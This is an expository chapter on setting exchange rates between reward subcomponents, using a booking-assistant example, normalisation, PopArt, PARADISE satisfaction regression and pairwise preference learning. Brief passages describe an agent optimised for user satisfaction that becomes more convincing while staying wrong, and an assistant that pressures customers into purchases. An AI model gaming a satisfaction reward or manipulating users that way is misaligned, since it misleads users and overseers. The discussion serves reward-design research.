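This evidence is weaker than it looks because Monat built the problems around tiny price differences, which his method is designed to shrink, and decided which ranking counted as correct. A participant who preferred the cheapest car might have wanted to save the extra $100. The method also assumes that people who call price important already have a range of prices in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that such a range explained their results, but Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than those based on other ranges.

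The more certain benefit of a fixed range is that new data can't change it. Suppose the company uses the whole five-point rating scale, a range of 4 points, and treats 0 minutes as excellent and 20 as terrible. Equal weights then give λ = 4/20 = 0.2, whether or not E is included. If the company treated 60 minutes as terrible instead, λ would be 0.067 and A would win. The endpoints affect the exchange rate as much as the weights do, so whoever approves the weights has to see the endpoints too.

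### Spreads that change during training

Normalisation is riskier when the spread comes from the agent's own behaviour, because training changes that behaviour. An untrained assistant might often get lost and spend an hour on a booking, as in E. A designer who normalises over recent bookings with equal weights would start with λ near 0.026, which favours A. As training eliminates the hour-long bookings, λ rises to 0.167 and B becomes the best behaviour. If the assistant then drops C and alternates between A and B, λ falls to 0.083 and the reward no longer distinguishes the two.

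The problem gets worse when the agent's booking times become consistent. If every recent booking took between 5.9 and 6.1 minutes while satisfaction still varied by 1.5 points, equal weights would give λ = 1.5/0.2 = 7.5. One minute would then offset 7.5 rating points on a scale only 4 points wide. Using the widest range seen since training began avoids this, but one early booking like E would then keep λ at 0.026 permanently.

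The safest approach is to measure the spreads once, on a reference set that represents the situations the agent will face, and then keep them fixed during training. The designer can still update them between runs, as long as the weights change to compensate.

### Rescaling the learning without changing the goal

Tracking changing spreads during training is useful for a reason unrelated to trade-offs. Many agents learn a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come, usually with a neural network. When the rewards are very large, the network's errors are large too, and each correction can overshoot. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that under plain gradient descent, doubling the size of the target quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers.

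They propose a method called PopArt, in which the network learns a normalised target and the software converts its output back:

prediction = σ·(network output) + μ

Here μ is a running mean of the targets and σ is a running standard deviation. After each new target Y, the software moves μ a small fraction β of the way towards Y and updates a running mean of Y² in the same way. It then computes σ² as the running mean of Y² minus μ².

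Changing only μ and σ would alter every prediction the network makes, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to cancel the effect. If σ is 2, μ is 3 and the network outputs 0.5, the prediction is 4. When σ rises to 4 and μ to 5, PopArt adjusts the last layer to output −0.25, which keeps the prediction at 4. The network can then train on targets of a manageable size while the agent still optimizes the original reward.

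*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test of PopArt on Catch, a simple game, with 12 runs per condition. At the normal reward scale, a standard learning algorithm scored 0.993 without PopArt and 0.975 with it. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, the algorithm scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. Both versions failed when all rewards were divided by 1,000. The best policy is the same at all three scales, so the failures came from the learning process.

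The benefit depends on the rest of the training setup. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the size of each update, seemed to cancel out much of the difference in scale when the network made a single prediction.

The designer can tell whether a rescaling step changes the goal by checking whether it changes λ. If the code computes satisfaction − 0.2·minutes and then divides the total by a positive constant, λ stays at 0.2. When a network has separate outputs for satisfaction and minutes, *Return-based Scaling* keeps separate PopArt statistics for each. λ still stays at 0.2 if the code converts each prediction back to its own unit before combining them. If the code instead applies the 0.2 to the normalised outputs, the true λ is 0.2 times the ratio of satisfaction's standard deviation to that of minutes. For A, B and C, this is 0.2 · 0.167 = 0.033,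 and A ranks first.

Clipping also changes the goal. Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to replace the common practice of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 when training agents on Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but an agent trained with clipped rewards gets 1 for it, the same as for far smaller rewards. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often rather than to collect large ones. If a booking designer set λ = 0.2 and capped the time penalty at 1 point, minutes after the fifth would add no penalty, and A would score 3.5, B 3.0 and C 2.4.

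### Resetting the constants for each building

Sinergym, the simulator of building energy use, has users normalise by hand. Its standard reward is

r = −ω·λ_P·(power) − (1 − ω)·λ_T·(discomfort)

where ω is the weight on power, λ_P and λ_T are the constants that users reset for each building, and discomfort measures in degrees how far the indoor temperature is from the comfort limits.

Suppose a small building typically draws 10 kilowatts and a large one draws 100. If the designer sets λ_P to one divided by each building's typical power, λ_T to 1 per degree and ω to one half, one degree of discomfort offsets 10 kilowatts in the small building and 100 in the large one. This is reasonable if the large building holds ten times as many people, since each degree affects more of them. But if it holds the same number and draws more power because it leaks heat, the controller will use ten times as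 much power to prevent the same discomfort. Matching the magnitudes gives the same scaling factors in both cases, so the designer has to check how many kilowatts a degree offsets in each building.

Sinergym also offers a version that divides each penalty by its highest value so far in the simulation, which makes both constants unnecessary. According to the documentation, this reward is imprecise at the start of a run. For example, a reading of 10 kilowatts counts as half the maximum while the highest consumption so far is 20, but as an eighth once consumption has reached 80.

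### Measuring the constants for each model and task

In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) train language models whose output must obey a formal grammar, and they measure their constants before training starts. They add two rewards, both computed by a frozen copy of the original model. The direct reward rises with the probability the frozen model assigns to the output given the input, and the reverse reward rises with the probability it assigns to the input given only the output. Both are average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), so they share a unit.

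Their spreads still differ widely. For each combination of task, model size and sampling setting, the researchers had the frozen model generate groups of outputs for 100 held-out inputs. They measured the standard deviation of each reward within every group and averaged the results. Training used these averages as fixed constants, unlike methods that recompute the spread for every new group of outputs. In the table, a "1B" model has about one billion parameters. The last column shows how many units of direct reward offset one unit of reverse reward when the weights are equal.

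| Task and model size | Spread of direct reward | Spread of reverse reward | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glosses, 1B | 1.138 | 0.973 | 1.2 |
| Named entities, 1B | 0.805 | 0.277 | 2.9 |
| Classifying abstracts, 1B | 0.534 | 0.027 | 20.2 |
| Classifying abstracts, 3B | 0.210 | 0.017 | 12.6 |
| Classifying abstracts, 8B | 0.135 | 0.014 | 9.7 |

The number of samples per group matters less. When the researchers drew nine instead of three, the 1B model's rate for classifying abstracts rose from 20.2 to 23.3.

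The reverse reward varied about a twentieth as much as the direct reward, so without normalisation it would have had almost no influence on classification. With normalisation and equal weights, the trained model beat the untrained one on all three tasks at all three model sizes when both picked the most likely permitted token at each step.

But equal weights weren't always best. With the 1B model, a weight of 0.25 on the reverse reward raised the score for named entities from 0.578 to 0.625 and for classification from 0.394 to 0.407. For classification, this weight corresponds to an exchange rate of 6.7 instead of 20.2. Glosses scored slightly higher with a weight of 0.75, but the gain, from 0.570 to 0.576, is too small to mean much because the researchers trained each configuration only once. They could compare the weights only because they had correct answers to score the outputs against.

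## Asking people for the trade-off, directly or through overall ratings

After fixing both scales, from 1 to 5 rating points and from 20 minutes to 0, the booking designer still needs to find out how much each metric is worth. The designer can ask customers or managers for the trade-off directly. Alternatively, people can rate whole conversations, and the designer can estimate the trade-off by regression, which fits a formula to their ratings.

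### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people score improvements instead of metrics:

1. The designer describes a booking at the bad end of both scales, with a rating of 1 and a duration of 20 minutes.
2. The person chooses which improvement to make first, raising the rating from 1 to 5 or cutting the time from 20 minutes to 0. That improvement gets 100 points.
3. The person gives the other improvement between 0 and 100 points, where 50 means that it is worth half as much.
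4. The designer divides the points by the size of each improvement.

Suppose a manager ranks satisfaction first and gives time 60 points. A rating point is then worth 100/4 = 25 and a minute 60/20 = 3, so λ = 3/25 = 0.12 and B earns the highest reward. The manager's scores don't have to be precise, because B is selected whenever time scores above 42 with satisfaction ranked first, or satisfaction scores above 60 with time ranked first. With more metrics, people rank all the improvements and score each against the top one.

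Naming both ends of each scale reduces the range effect, but people also seem to spread their points too evenly. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, surveyed 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about seven features of glucose monitors, such as monthly cost and precision. Each participant completed a swing-weighting exercise and made a series of choices between whole devices. Cost had the largest weight with both methods. In swing weighting its average weight was 1.4 times that of the least important feature, but in the choices it was 14.9 times. More than 55% of participants gave the same number of points to at least two features. Participants also found swing weighting harder to understand, rating its ease at 3.85 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 for the choices.

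Averaging partly explains why the weights are so even. Whichello and colleagues also calculated weights from the rankings alone, using a formula that gives each person's top feature 0.37 and bottom feature 0.02. The averages still ranged only from 0.11 to 0.18, so participants must have ranked the features in very different orders. They may have wanted different things, or some may have ranked carelessly. A designer should look at the individual answers before averaging them.

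Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, found a similar gap among 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. Five-year survival received 31–33% of the total weight in swing weighting and 59–63% in choices between treatments. For the Italian patients, one percentage point of survival offsets about 2.9 points of extra risk of extreme tiredness according to their swing weights, and about 6.6 points according to their choices.

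The researchers suspect that people score minor improvements too generously because they give up nothing by giving a high score. When 14 of the patients had to divide a fixed 100 points instead, their weights came closer to the choices, though 14 people are too few to be sure. Swing weighting was also meant for interviews with a trained facilitator, but both studies used online surveys. The choices were hypothetical too, so neither study could show which method came closer to what patients wanted.

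For the booking assistant, λ moves towards 4/20 = 0.2, the ratio of the two ranges, as the scores become more equal. If a manager would give time a score of 30 after careful thought, λ is 0.06, which selects A. If the manager writes down 70 instead, λ is 0.14, which selects B. The closer people's scores are to equal, the more the result depends on the endpoints the designer chose.

People can also find it hard to value points in the middle of a scale. According to *Treatment preferences in spinal muscular atrophy*, respondents in a pilot survey struggled to value the levels of each attribute and used rules of thumb instead, treating value as proportional to the number on the scale. A customer might likewise say that 10 minutes is half as bad as 20 because 10 is half of 20, even if only the later minutes annoy them.

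### Indifference questions

An indifference question is a direct request for the exchange rate, such as "How many extra minutes would you accept for one more rating point?" Someone who answers 5 has a λ of 1/5 = 0.2. The calculation doesn't use the endpoints of either scale.

Many people will find it easier to answer yes or no than to name a number. The designer can offer a 3-point booking that takes 6 minutes and a 4-point booking that takes longer, then vary the longer time. If a customer accepts the better booking at 10 minutes but refuses it at 14, one point is worth between 4 and 8 minutes to them, and λ lies between 0.125 and 0.25. To choose among A, B and C, the designer needs to ask only whether the customer would wait 3 extra minutes for a rating point and whether they would wait 12. B wins if they would wait 3 but not 12, because a point is then worth between 3 and 12 minutes to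 them.

*Patient-centered benefit-risk analysis of transcatheter aortic valve replacement* describes a survey of this kind about two ways of replacing a heart valve. Patients repeatedly chose between making the procedure minimally invasive and improving one other attribute by a stated amount. The aim was to find how much of the other attribute they would give up for the less invasive procedure. This method works even when one metric has only two levels, because the designer can adjust the other. For a booking assistant, the designer could ask people how long a wait would be as bad as a failed booking.

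People asked for λ directly may not have a stable one, but the designer can check their answers against each other. If one rating point is worth 5 minutes and one minute is worth $2, a rating point should be worth $10. Someone who says $25 has given two different exchange rates. The designer can also reverse the question and ask how many minutes the customer would need to save before giving up a point. People often demand more to give something up than they would give to get it (the endowment effect). A customer might wait 5 minutes to gain a point but insist on saving 8 before losing one. Their λ then lies between 0.125 and 0.2, and B wins throughout that range.

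A rating point also means different things to different people. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers rated a virtual assistant that a human was secretly operating. On a five-point scale, the harshest rater gave an average of 1.5 and the most generous 4.9. The designer should therefore show people a typical 3-point booking and a typical 4-point one instead of asking about "one more point".

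### Estimating weights from user satisfaction

People who can't state an exchange rate can usually say how satisfied they were. Walker and colleagues based PARADISE on this idea to solve a problem much like the booking designer's. Earlier researchers had compared two agents that gave train times. One confirmed each detail explicitly and completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long as the other's. The researchers couldn't say whether success or speed mattered more.

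With PARADISE, the designer has people use different versions of a system and fill in a satisfaction survey afterwards. For each conversation, the designer also measures task success and costs such as the number of utterances. The measure of success is κ (kappa), which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the agent and user got right, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. κ is 1 when everything is right and 0 when the result is no better than chance. The designer converts κ and the costs to z-scores and runs a regression to find the weights that best predict satisfaction.

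Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users, eight with each train agent. Satisfaction ran from 1 to 6. The candidate predictors were κ, the number of utterances and the number of repairs, which are utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding. The result was

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

where N stands for the z-score. The formula accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. They left out the number of utterances because it added nothing significant, partly because its correlation with repairs was 0.91.

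The weights 0.40 and 0.78 apply to normalised metrics, so the designer has to convert them before using them on raw values. In the data for the 16 users, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for κ and 12.3 for repairs. Dividing each weight by its metric's standard deviation gives scaling factors of about 1.15 on κ and 0.063 on repairs, so an increase in κ from 0 to 1 offsets about 18 repairs. People can judge a trade-off in this form, so the designer could ask users whether they would put up with 18 corrections to get the right train instead of a random one.

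Which agent looks better depends on the exchange rate. The agent that confirmed everything had a higher average κ (0.83 versus 0.66) but needed more repairs per conversation (27 versus about 10). The formula gave it a score of −0.44 and the other agent 0.44, although the difference could be due to chance (p < 0.07).

*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied PARADISE to TOOT, a working agent for train schedules. Speech recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time were the best predictors of satisfaction. The formula fit these real data less closely, accounting for 55% of the variance in satisfaction.

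### Metrics that rise and fall together

If long conversations are nearly always the ones with many repairs, a regression can't reliably show which of the two annoys people. In their 2006 critique, *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn that small errors in the data can then change the weights a lot. They advise removing one metric from any pair with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7.

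This makes the weights more stable, but they now depend on which metric the designer removes. Suppose the designer of the train agents had logged utterances but not repairs. The same 16 users would then give

Performance = 0.23·N(κ) − 0.81·N(utterances)

which accounts for 87% of the variance, nearly as much as before. But the weight on task success has fallen from 0.40 to 0.23, and it no longer passes the usual 5% test of significance. Walker and colleagues keep only significant predictors, so by their procedure the designer would remove task success from the formula altogether. An agent trained on what was left would learn to end conversations quickly, whether or not the user got a train.

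The booking assistant has the same problem if the designer logs both minutes and the number of questions. To separate their effects, the designer could add short delays to some conversations at random without changing the questions. If separating them isn't worth the trouble, it's safer to treat the two as one penalty than to interpret their individual weights.

### When a coefficient is not a preference

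Even with uncorrelated metrics, a regression on ordinary logs may not measure how much people mind waiting. Because A finds better offers than the faster B and C, a regression on minutes alone would give time a positive weight and reward the assistant for being slow. Difficult requests also take longer and turn out worse, so a regression that ignores difficulty may instead overstate how much people mind waiting.

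Walker and colleagues assumed that users were randomly assigned to the two agents, which makes the comparison between agents fair, but the number of repairs was not randomly assigned. A user with an unclear phone line might need more repairs and also get the wrong train, and the regression would then attribute some of the dissatisfaction with the train to the repairs.

The designer can avoid this by writing descriptions of bookings and varying the metrics independently. Instead of rating their own experience, managers then score how good each described booking is for the company overall:

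| Described booking | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 4.5 points, 3 minutes | 90 |
| 4.5 points, 12 minutes | 65 |
| 2.5 points, 3 minutes | 50 |
| 2.5 points, 12 minutes | 25 |

Two more rating points raise the score by 40, or 20 per point. Nine more minutes of waiting lower it by 25, or about 2.8 per minute, so λ is 2.8/20 = 0.14. The drop is the same at both levels of satisfaction, so these scores are also consistent with an additive reward. The drawback is that people are judging descriptions, and they may judge a 12-minute wait differently when they experience it.

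### Weights that don't transfer

Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran PARADISE on two versions of a system that gave weather forecasts. In the first experiment, with 76 users, a hidden human interpreted what people said and managed the conversation. In the second, with 68 users, the human only interpreted speech, and new software managed the conversation. Both groups answered the same eight survey questions, and the researchers added up the scores.

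In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of satisfaction was how often the system replied that it didn't have the information, with a weight of −0.69. In the second, satisfaction depended on how often the system checked details (−0.30), on elapsed time (−0.23) and on κ (0.18). The two formulas shared no predictors. They accounted for 44% and 18% of the variance at first, and for 58% and 26% after the researchers removed about a tenth of the data as outliers.

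Missing information probably stopped mattering because the new software steered users towards forecasts that the system did have. If a designer had trained the second system with the weights from the first, it would have learned to avoid something its users no longer minded, and it would have ignored how much of their time it took. Walker and colleagues also advised caution about applying a formula to other agents or tasks. The problem is especially serious in reinforcement learning because training is supposed to change the system, so a designer who uses this method has to collect new ratings as the agent's behaviour changes.

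The weights also depend on what the survey asks. The questions in the PARADISE survey range from whether the system was easy to understand to whether the user would use it regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič report Hone and Graham's objection that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. When Hajdinjak and Mihelič added up the answers to only the four questions that seemed to concern how the system managed the conversation, the weight on κ in the second experiment rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and elapsed time dropped out of the formula.

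### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues applied PARADISE to GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026). They hired 49 programmers to use Copilot to check whether a medical records system met requirements drawn from HIPAA, an American law that protects health data. For each requirement, the programmers judged Copilot's verdict, its reasoning and the code it pointed to.

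The regression covered 32 conversations and began with 21 predictors. Three remained at the end:

Satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per reply) − 0.485·N(turns giving information) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

In the original units, one more proactive turn offsets about 35 extra words per reply. Task success was the last predictor removed, with a p-value of 0.134.

These weights deserve little confidence. The starting formula accounted for about 73% of the variance, but with only 32 conversations, 21 columns of random numbers would account for 68% on average. With so little data, a p-value of 0.134 doesn't show that success had no effect. The researchers conclude that giving users too much information hurts satisfaction. But the number of informative turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may have disliked long conversations instead.

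More worryingly, programmers rated their agreement with Copilot's verdicts at 3.27 out of 4 on average, but the verdicts scored only 0.38 against expert judgements on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. For the location of the relevant code, average agreement was 3.34 and F1 was 0.20. One programmer strongly agreed when Copilot cited a file for resetting passwords as evidence about creating them.

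Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, proposed using such a formula as feedback from which an agent could learn. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against using their own formula this way: "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect the resulting system to be more convincing when it is wrong, but no more accurate.

People do sometimes notice success, though. *AURA* (2025) had participants compare conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. One agent completed 36% of retail tasks and another 15%, but both scored the same on a broader measure of how they handled the conversation. Task completion still strongly predicted satisfaction. This may be because people can see whether a shop has exchanged an item more easily than they can check a claim about unfamiliar code.

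A booking assistant falls in between. Customers notice the wait immediately but may not discover a bad connection or a hidden fee until weeks later. A survey at the end of the conversation would therefore give waiting time too much weight relative to the quality of the trip. Asking again after the trip would correct some of that bias.

### When satisfaction is one of the subrewards

PARADISE uses satisfaction to settle trade-offs between other metrics, so it can't settle a trade-off between satisfaction and another metric. If the designer regresses satisfaction on both satisfaction and minutes, satisfaction predicts itself perfectly and gets a scaling factor of 1, while minutes get 0. Regressing satisfaction on minutes alone shows, at best, how much a minute of waiting lowers the rating. The designer needs that number to avoid counting time twice, but it doesn't determine how many rating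 points the company should give up to save a minute.

The designer therefore needs a criterion outside the reward. Walker and colleagues mention willingness to pay for or use a system as possible alternatives to satisfaction. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) extends their approach to whether a conversation ends in a sale, and finds that good conversations don't necessarily lead to one. For the booking assistant, the criterion could be whether customers come back. The company could regress return visits on ratings and minutes, and take λ from the ratio of the two effects.

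The company still has to check whether a faster assistant causes customers to return. Business travellers may book quickly and return often because they travel for work. The company also has to be sure that the criterion is what it wants. An assistant that pressures people into buying might do very well on sales, and if the company estimated λ from sales, it would be counting that as a success.

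## Learning the scaling factors from comparisons of behaviour

Someone who can't say how many rating points a minute is worth can often say which of two bookings went better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed learning robots' rewards from such comparisons, because people struggle to say numerically how much reward a movement deserves. Each answer contains little information, so the designer has to combine several to estimate λ.

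### What a single choice shows

Suppose a manager judges bookings for the company and always prefers the one with the higher reward, calculated with a λ that the designer doesn't know. If the manager chooses B over A, λ must be above 0.083, and if the manager chooses B over C, it must be below 0.333, because the best behaviour changes at those values.

To narrow this range, the designer can ask the manager to choose between a 4.0-point booking that takes 6 minutes and a 3.4-point booking that takes 3 minutes. They differ by 0.6 points and 3 minutes, so their rewards are equal at λ = 0.2. λ lies between 0.083 and 0.2 if the manager picks the better-rated booking, and between 0.2 and 0.333 if the manager picks the quicker one.

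Some questions reveal almost nothing about λ. A booking that earns 4.5 points in 3 minutes beats one that earns 2.5 points in 12 minutes at every positive λ. A few pairs like this can show whether the manager is paying attention, but a designer who draws pairs from the logs at random may waste many questions on them.

### Allowing for inconsistent answers

Real people sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when the two are close. Most researchers allow for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let Φ (phi) be the list of a trajectory's metric totals, so that Φ(B) is 4.0 points and 6 minutes, and let w be the list of scaling factors, here 1 and −λ. Then w·Φ is the reward, and

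chance of choosing P over Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·w·(Φ(P) − Φ(Q))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. When β is 0, the person chooses either option with equal probability. When β is very large, they nearly always choose the option with the higher reward. With β = 4 and λ = 0.2, the manager would choose B over A 94% of the time and B over C 83% of the time. For the pair that ties at λ = 0.2, the manager would choose each option half the time.

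β and w appear in the formula only as a product. Setting β = 4 and w = (1, −0.2) gives exactly the same chances as β = 1 and w = (4, −0.8), so no number of comparisons can separate a consistent person with small scaling factors from an inconsistent person with large ones. The exchange rate is 0.2 in both cases, because β cancels when one factor is divided by the other.

The designer can also work backwards from the choices. The log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal β times the difference in reward. If B beats C 83.2% of the time and A 94.3% of the time, the log-odds are 1.6 and 2.8. With a for β times the factor on satisfaction and b for β times the penalty per minute, this means

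a − 3b = 1.6 and 6b − 0.5a = 2.8

The solution is a = 4 and b = 0.8, so λ = 0.8/4 = 0.2. With more pairs, the designer can run a logistic regression of the choices on the differences in satisfaction and minutes, and take λ from the ratio of the coefficients. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that such estimates converge on the true parameters if people choose as the model assumes.

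A little inconsistency in the manager's answers helps in estimating λ. A manager who always chooses B shows only that λ is between 0.083 and 0.333, while one who hesitates more over C than over A also shows how close each comparison was. Perfectly consistent answers can make the regression fail, because doubling both coefficients always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by limiting the length of w to at most 1. That length depends on the units, so the designer should normalise the metrics first and convert the weights back into scaling factors afterwards.

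### When people overlook a metric

The exchange rate is correct only if β is the same for both metrics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a version of the model in which each metric has its own β, which represents how much attention a person pays to that metric. The paper's robot arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, and the reward has named features such as the distance to each.

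In the booking example, the regression can estimate only the product of attention and importance. If the manager gives half as much attention to minutes as to ratings, the regression estimates a true λ of 0.15 as 0.075, and the designer selects A instead of B. The designer can't detect this error from the choices, because neglecting a metric has the same effect on them as caring less about it. The way the options are presented can therefore bias the estimate. If the rating appears in large type and the duration in small print, λ will probably come out too low.

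Telling people what to look at can also make learning worse. If the designer asks the manager to concentrate on waiting time, the manager will pick the shorter wait every time, which shows that waiting is bad but not how many rating points would make up for a longer wait. Merker and colleagues saw this in simulations where the robot named the feature it was unsure about. When it was unsure about only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

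The same instruction helped in their study of 12 people, perhaps because each person answered only ten questions per task, too few for the problem to outweigh the benefit. Even so, one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, which is what an exchange rate should specify. A designer who uses such instructions should drop them once it's clear whether people prefer higher or lower values of each metric.

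### Updating on a noisy answer

The designer can keep a probability for each possible λ, rather than a single estimate, and revise these probabilities after every answer. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose λ is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 or 0.40, each equally likely at first, and β is 4. The designer asks about the pair that ties at 0.2, and the manager picks the better-rated booking. Under the model, the chance of this answer is 86%, 65%, 35% and 8% at the four values of λ, respectively. To get the posterior, the designer multiplies each chance by the starting probability of 25% and rescales the results to sum to 1. The designer then asks about A and B, and the manager picks B.

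| λ | Best behaviour | At first | After the first answer | After both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| 0.15 | B | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.25 | B | 25% | 18% | 28% |
| 0.40 | C | 25% | 4% | 7% |

If the manager never made mistakes, the first answer would rule out 0.25 and 0.40. Because the manager sometimes does, that answer only makes them less likely, so one careless answer can't exclude the true value. After two answers, the probability that B is the right behaviour has risen from 50% to 72%.

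### Choosing the next question

People tire of making comparisons, so researchers have looked for ways to ask for fewer. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, argues that even the best methods for choosing questions require too many answers from these users.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume from the set of possible scaling factors. Without noise, this is like a guessing game in which each question halves the remaining range. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the best question compares two options that would tie if λ were 0.2. In a simulated driving task, their method learned faster than methods that didn't actively choose questions.

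Volume removal can favour uninformative questions when answers are noisy. If p is the model's probability that a person chooses one of the two options, averaged over the possible values of λ, the expected share of probability removed is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p = ½. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options also give p = ½, so a question that reveals nothing about λ gets the highest possible score. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search tended to settle on other questions.

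They propose maximising information gain instead:

information gain = H(p) − average of H(chance at each λ)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer in bits. It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the designer's uncertainty about what the manager will choose, and the second is how unsure the manager would be. The best question is therefore one that the designer can't predict but the manager finds easy. For the four equally likely values of λ and β = 4, the two methods give these scores:

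| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical bookings | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 points against 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 points against 10 minutes | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4.5 points in 3 minutes against 2.5 points in 12 minutes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two questions in the middle test the same exchange rate, but the one with larger differences is much more informative because the manager is less likely to make a mistake. But over a large difference, each minute may not have the same value. If the tenth minute annoys customers more than the second, the manager's answer combines this effect with that of λ.

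Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated ones they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The same researchers derived a stopping rule, which is to ask the manager another question only if the expected information outweighs the time it takes to answer. This requires another scaling factor, to convert between bits and the manager's time.

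Further questions are also pointless once B is best for every λ that is still plausible. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that methods based on parameter uncertainty can be suboptimal for this reason, and mentions an alternative based on regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong parameters. If the assistant acts on λ = 0.05 when the truth is 0.40, it chooses A and earns −0.3 instead of C's 1.8, a regret of 2.1. Confusing 0.15 with 0.25 causes no regret, since B is best for both. A designer who wants to avoid large regrets would therefore start by asking about A and C.

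Sometimes no available pair involves the right trade-off. On a route with one flight a day, A, B and C would all find the same offer, so everyone would prefer the quickest. Tung and colleagues therefore change the environment as well as the options. Their system draws several candidate sets of scaling factors from the posterior, finds the best behaviour under each, and looks for the pair with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different imagined settings, such as one where a stretch of road is gravel instead of grass. A booking designer could similarly write requests for which a longer search finds a better flight.

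In their study, 25 people answered six questions for each task. For a delivery robot, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the reference reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. But the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads, so the study didn't test whether the method recovers people's own trade-offs. The reference reward also penalised distance on asphalt five times as heavily as path length, and an instruction to avoid asphalt doesn't imply that ratio.

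### Asking how much better one option is

Comparisons can also let people say how strongly they prefer an option. The simplest way is to allow an "about equal" answer, which is strong evidence about λ when the options involve a real trade-off. If the manager can't choose between 0.6 points and 3 minutes, λ is probably close to 0.2. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) accepts such answers when training robots, and uses a separate constant for how much they count.

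Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, go further and let people move a slider between the two options. They assume the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end. Suppose the manager's λ is 0.2 and a difference of 0.7, the gap between B and A, is just enough to move the slider to the end, at 1. The manager then puts it at 0.57 towards B when comparing B with C, and at 0.43 towards C when comparing C with A.

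The designer doesn't know the 0.7, but it cancels out of the ratio:

(1 − 3λ) / (9λ − 1.5) = 0.57 / 0.43

The solution is λ = 0.2. Plain choices between the same options would show only that λ is between 0.167 and 0.333.

Wilde and colleagues first compared the slider with three-way answers (one option, the other, or about equal) in a simulated driving task with ten features. They measured how closely the direction of the learned w matched that of the true w, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the score was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three-way answers. With questions chosen by regret, the scores were 0.76 and 0.67. Yet with the slider, both ways of choosing questions led to behaviour that earned essentially all the available reward.

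The researchers then ran two online experiments, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. Participants cared about things like the choice of drink, the speed and whether the robot's arm passed over a pan. They answered ten questions in each format, and the researchers used the learned rewards to predict their answers to ten more slider questions. The scores below are log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means better predictions. Ease and fit are ratings out of 5.

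| Questions and format | Prediction score | How easy it was | How well the final behaviour fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three-way | −51.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Random, slider | −36.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Information gain, three-way | −46.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Information gain, slider | −28.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The slider led to much better predictions, but people found the three-way format easier and considered it at least as expressive. The differences in how well the final behaviour fit people's preferences weren't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that ten questions of either kind may have been enough to find a good behaviour in such a simple task.

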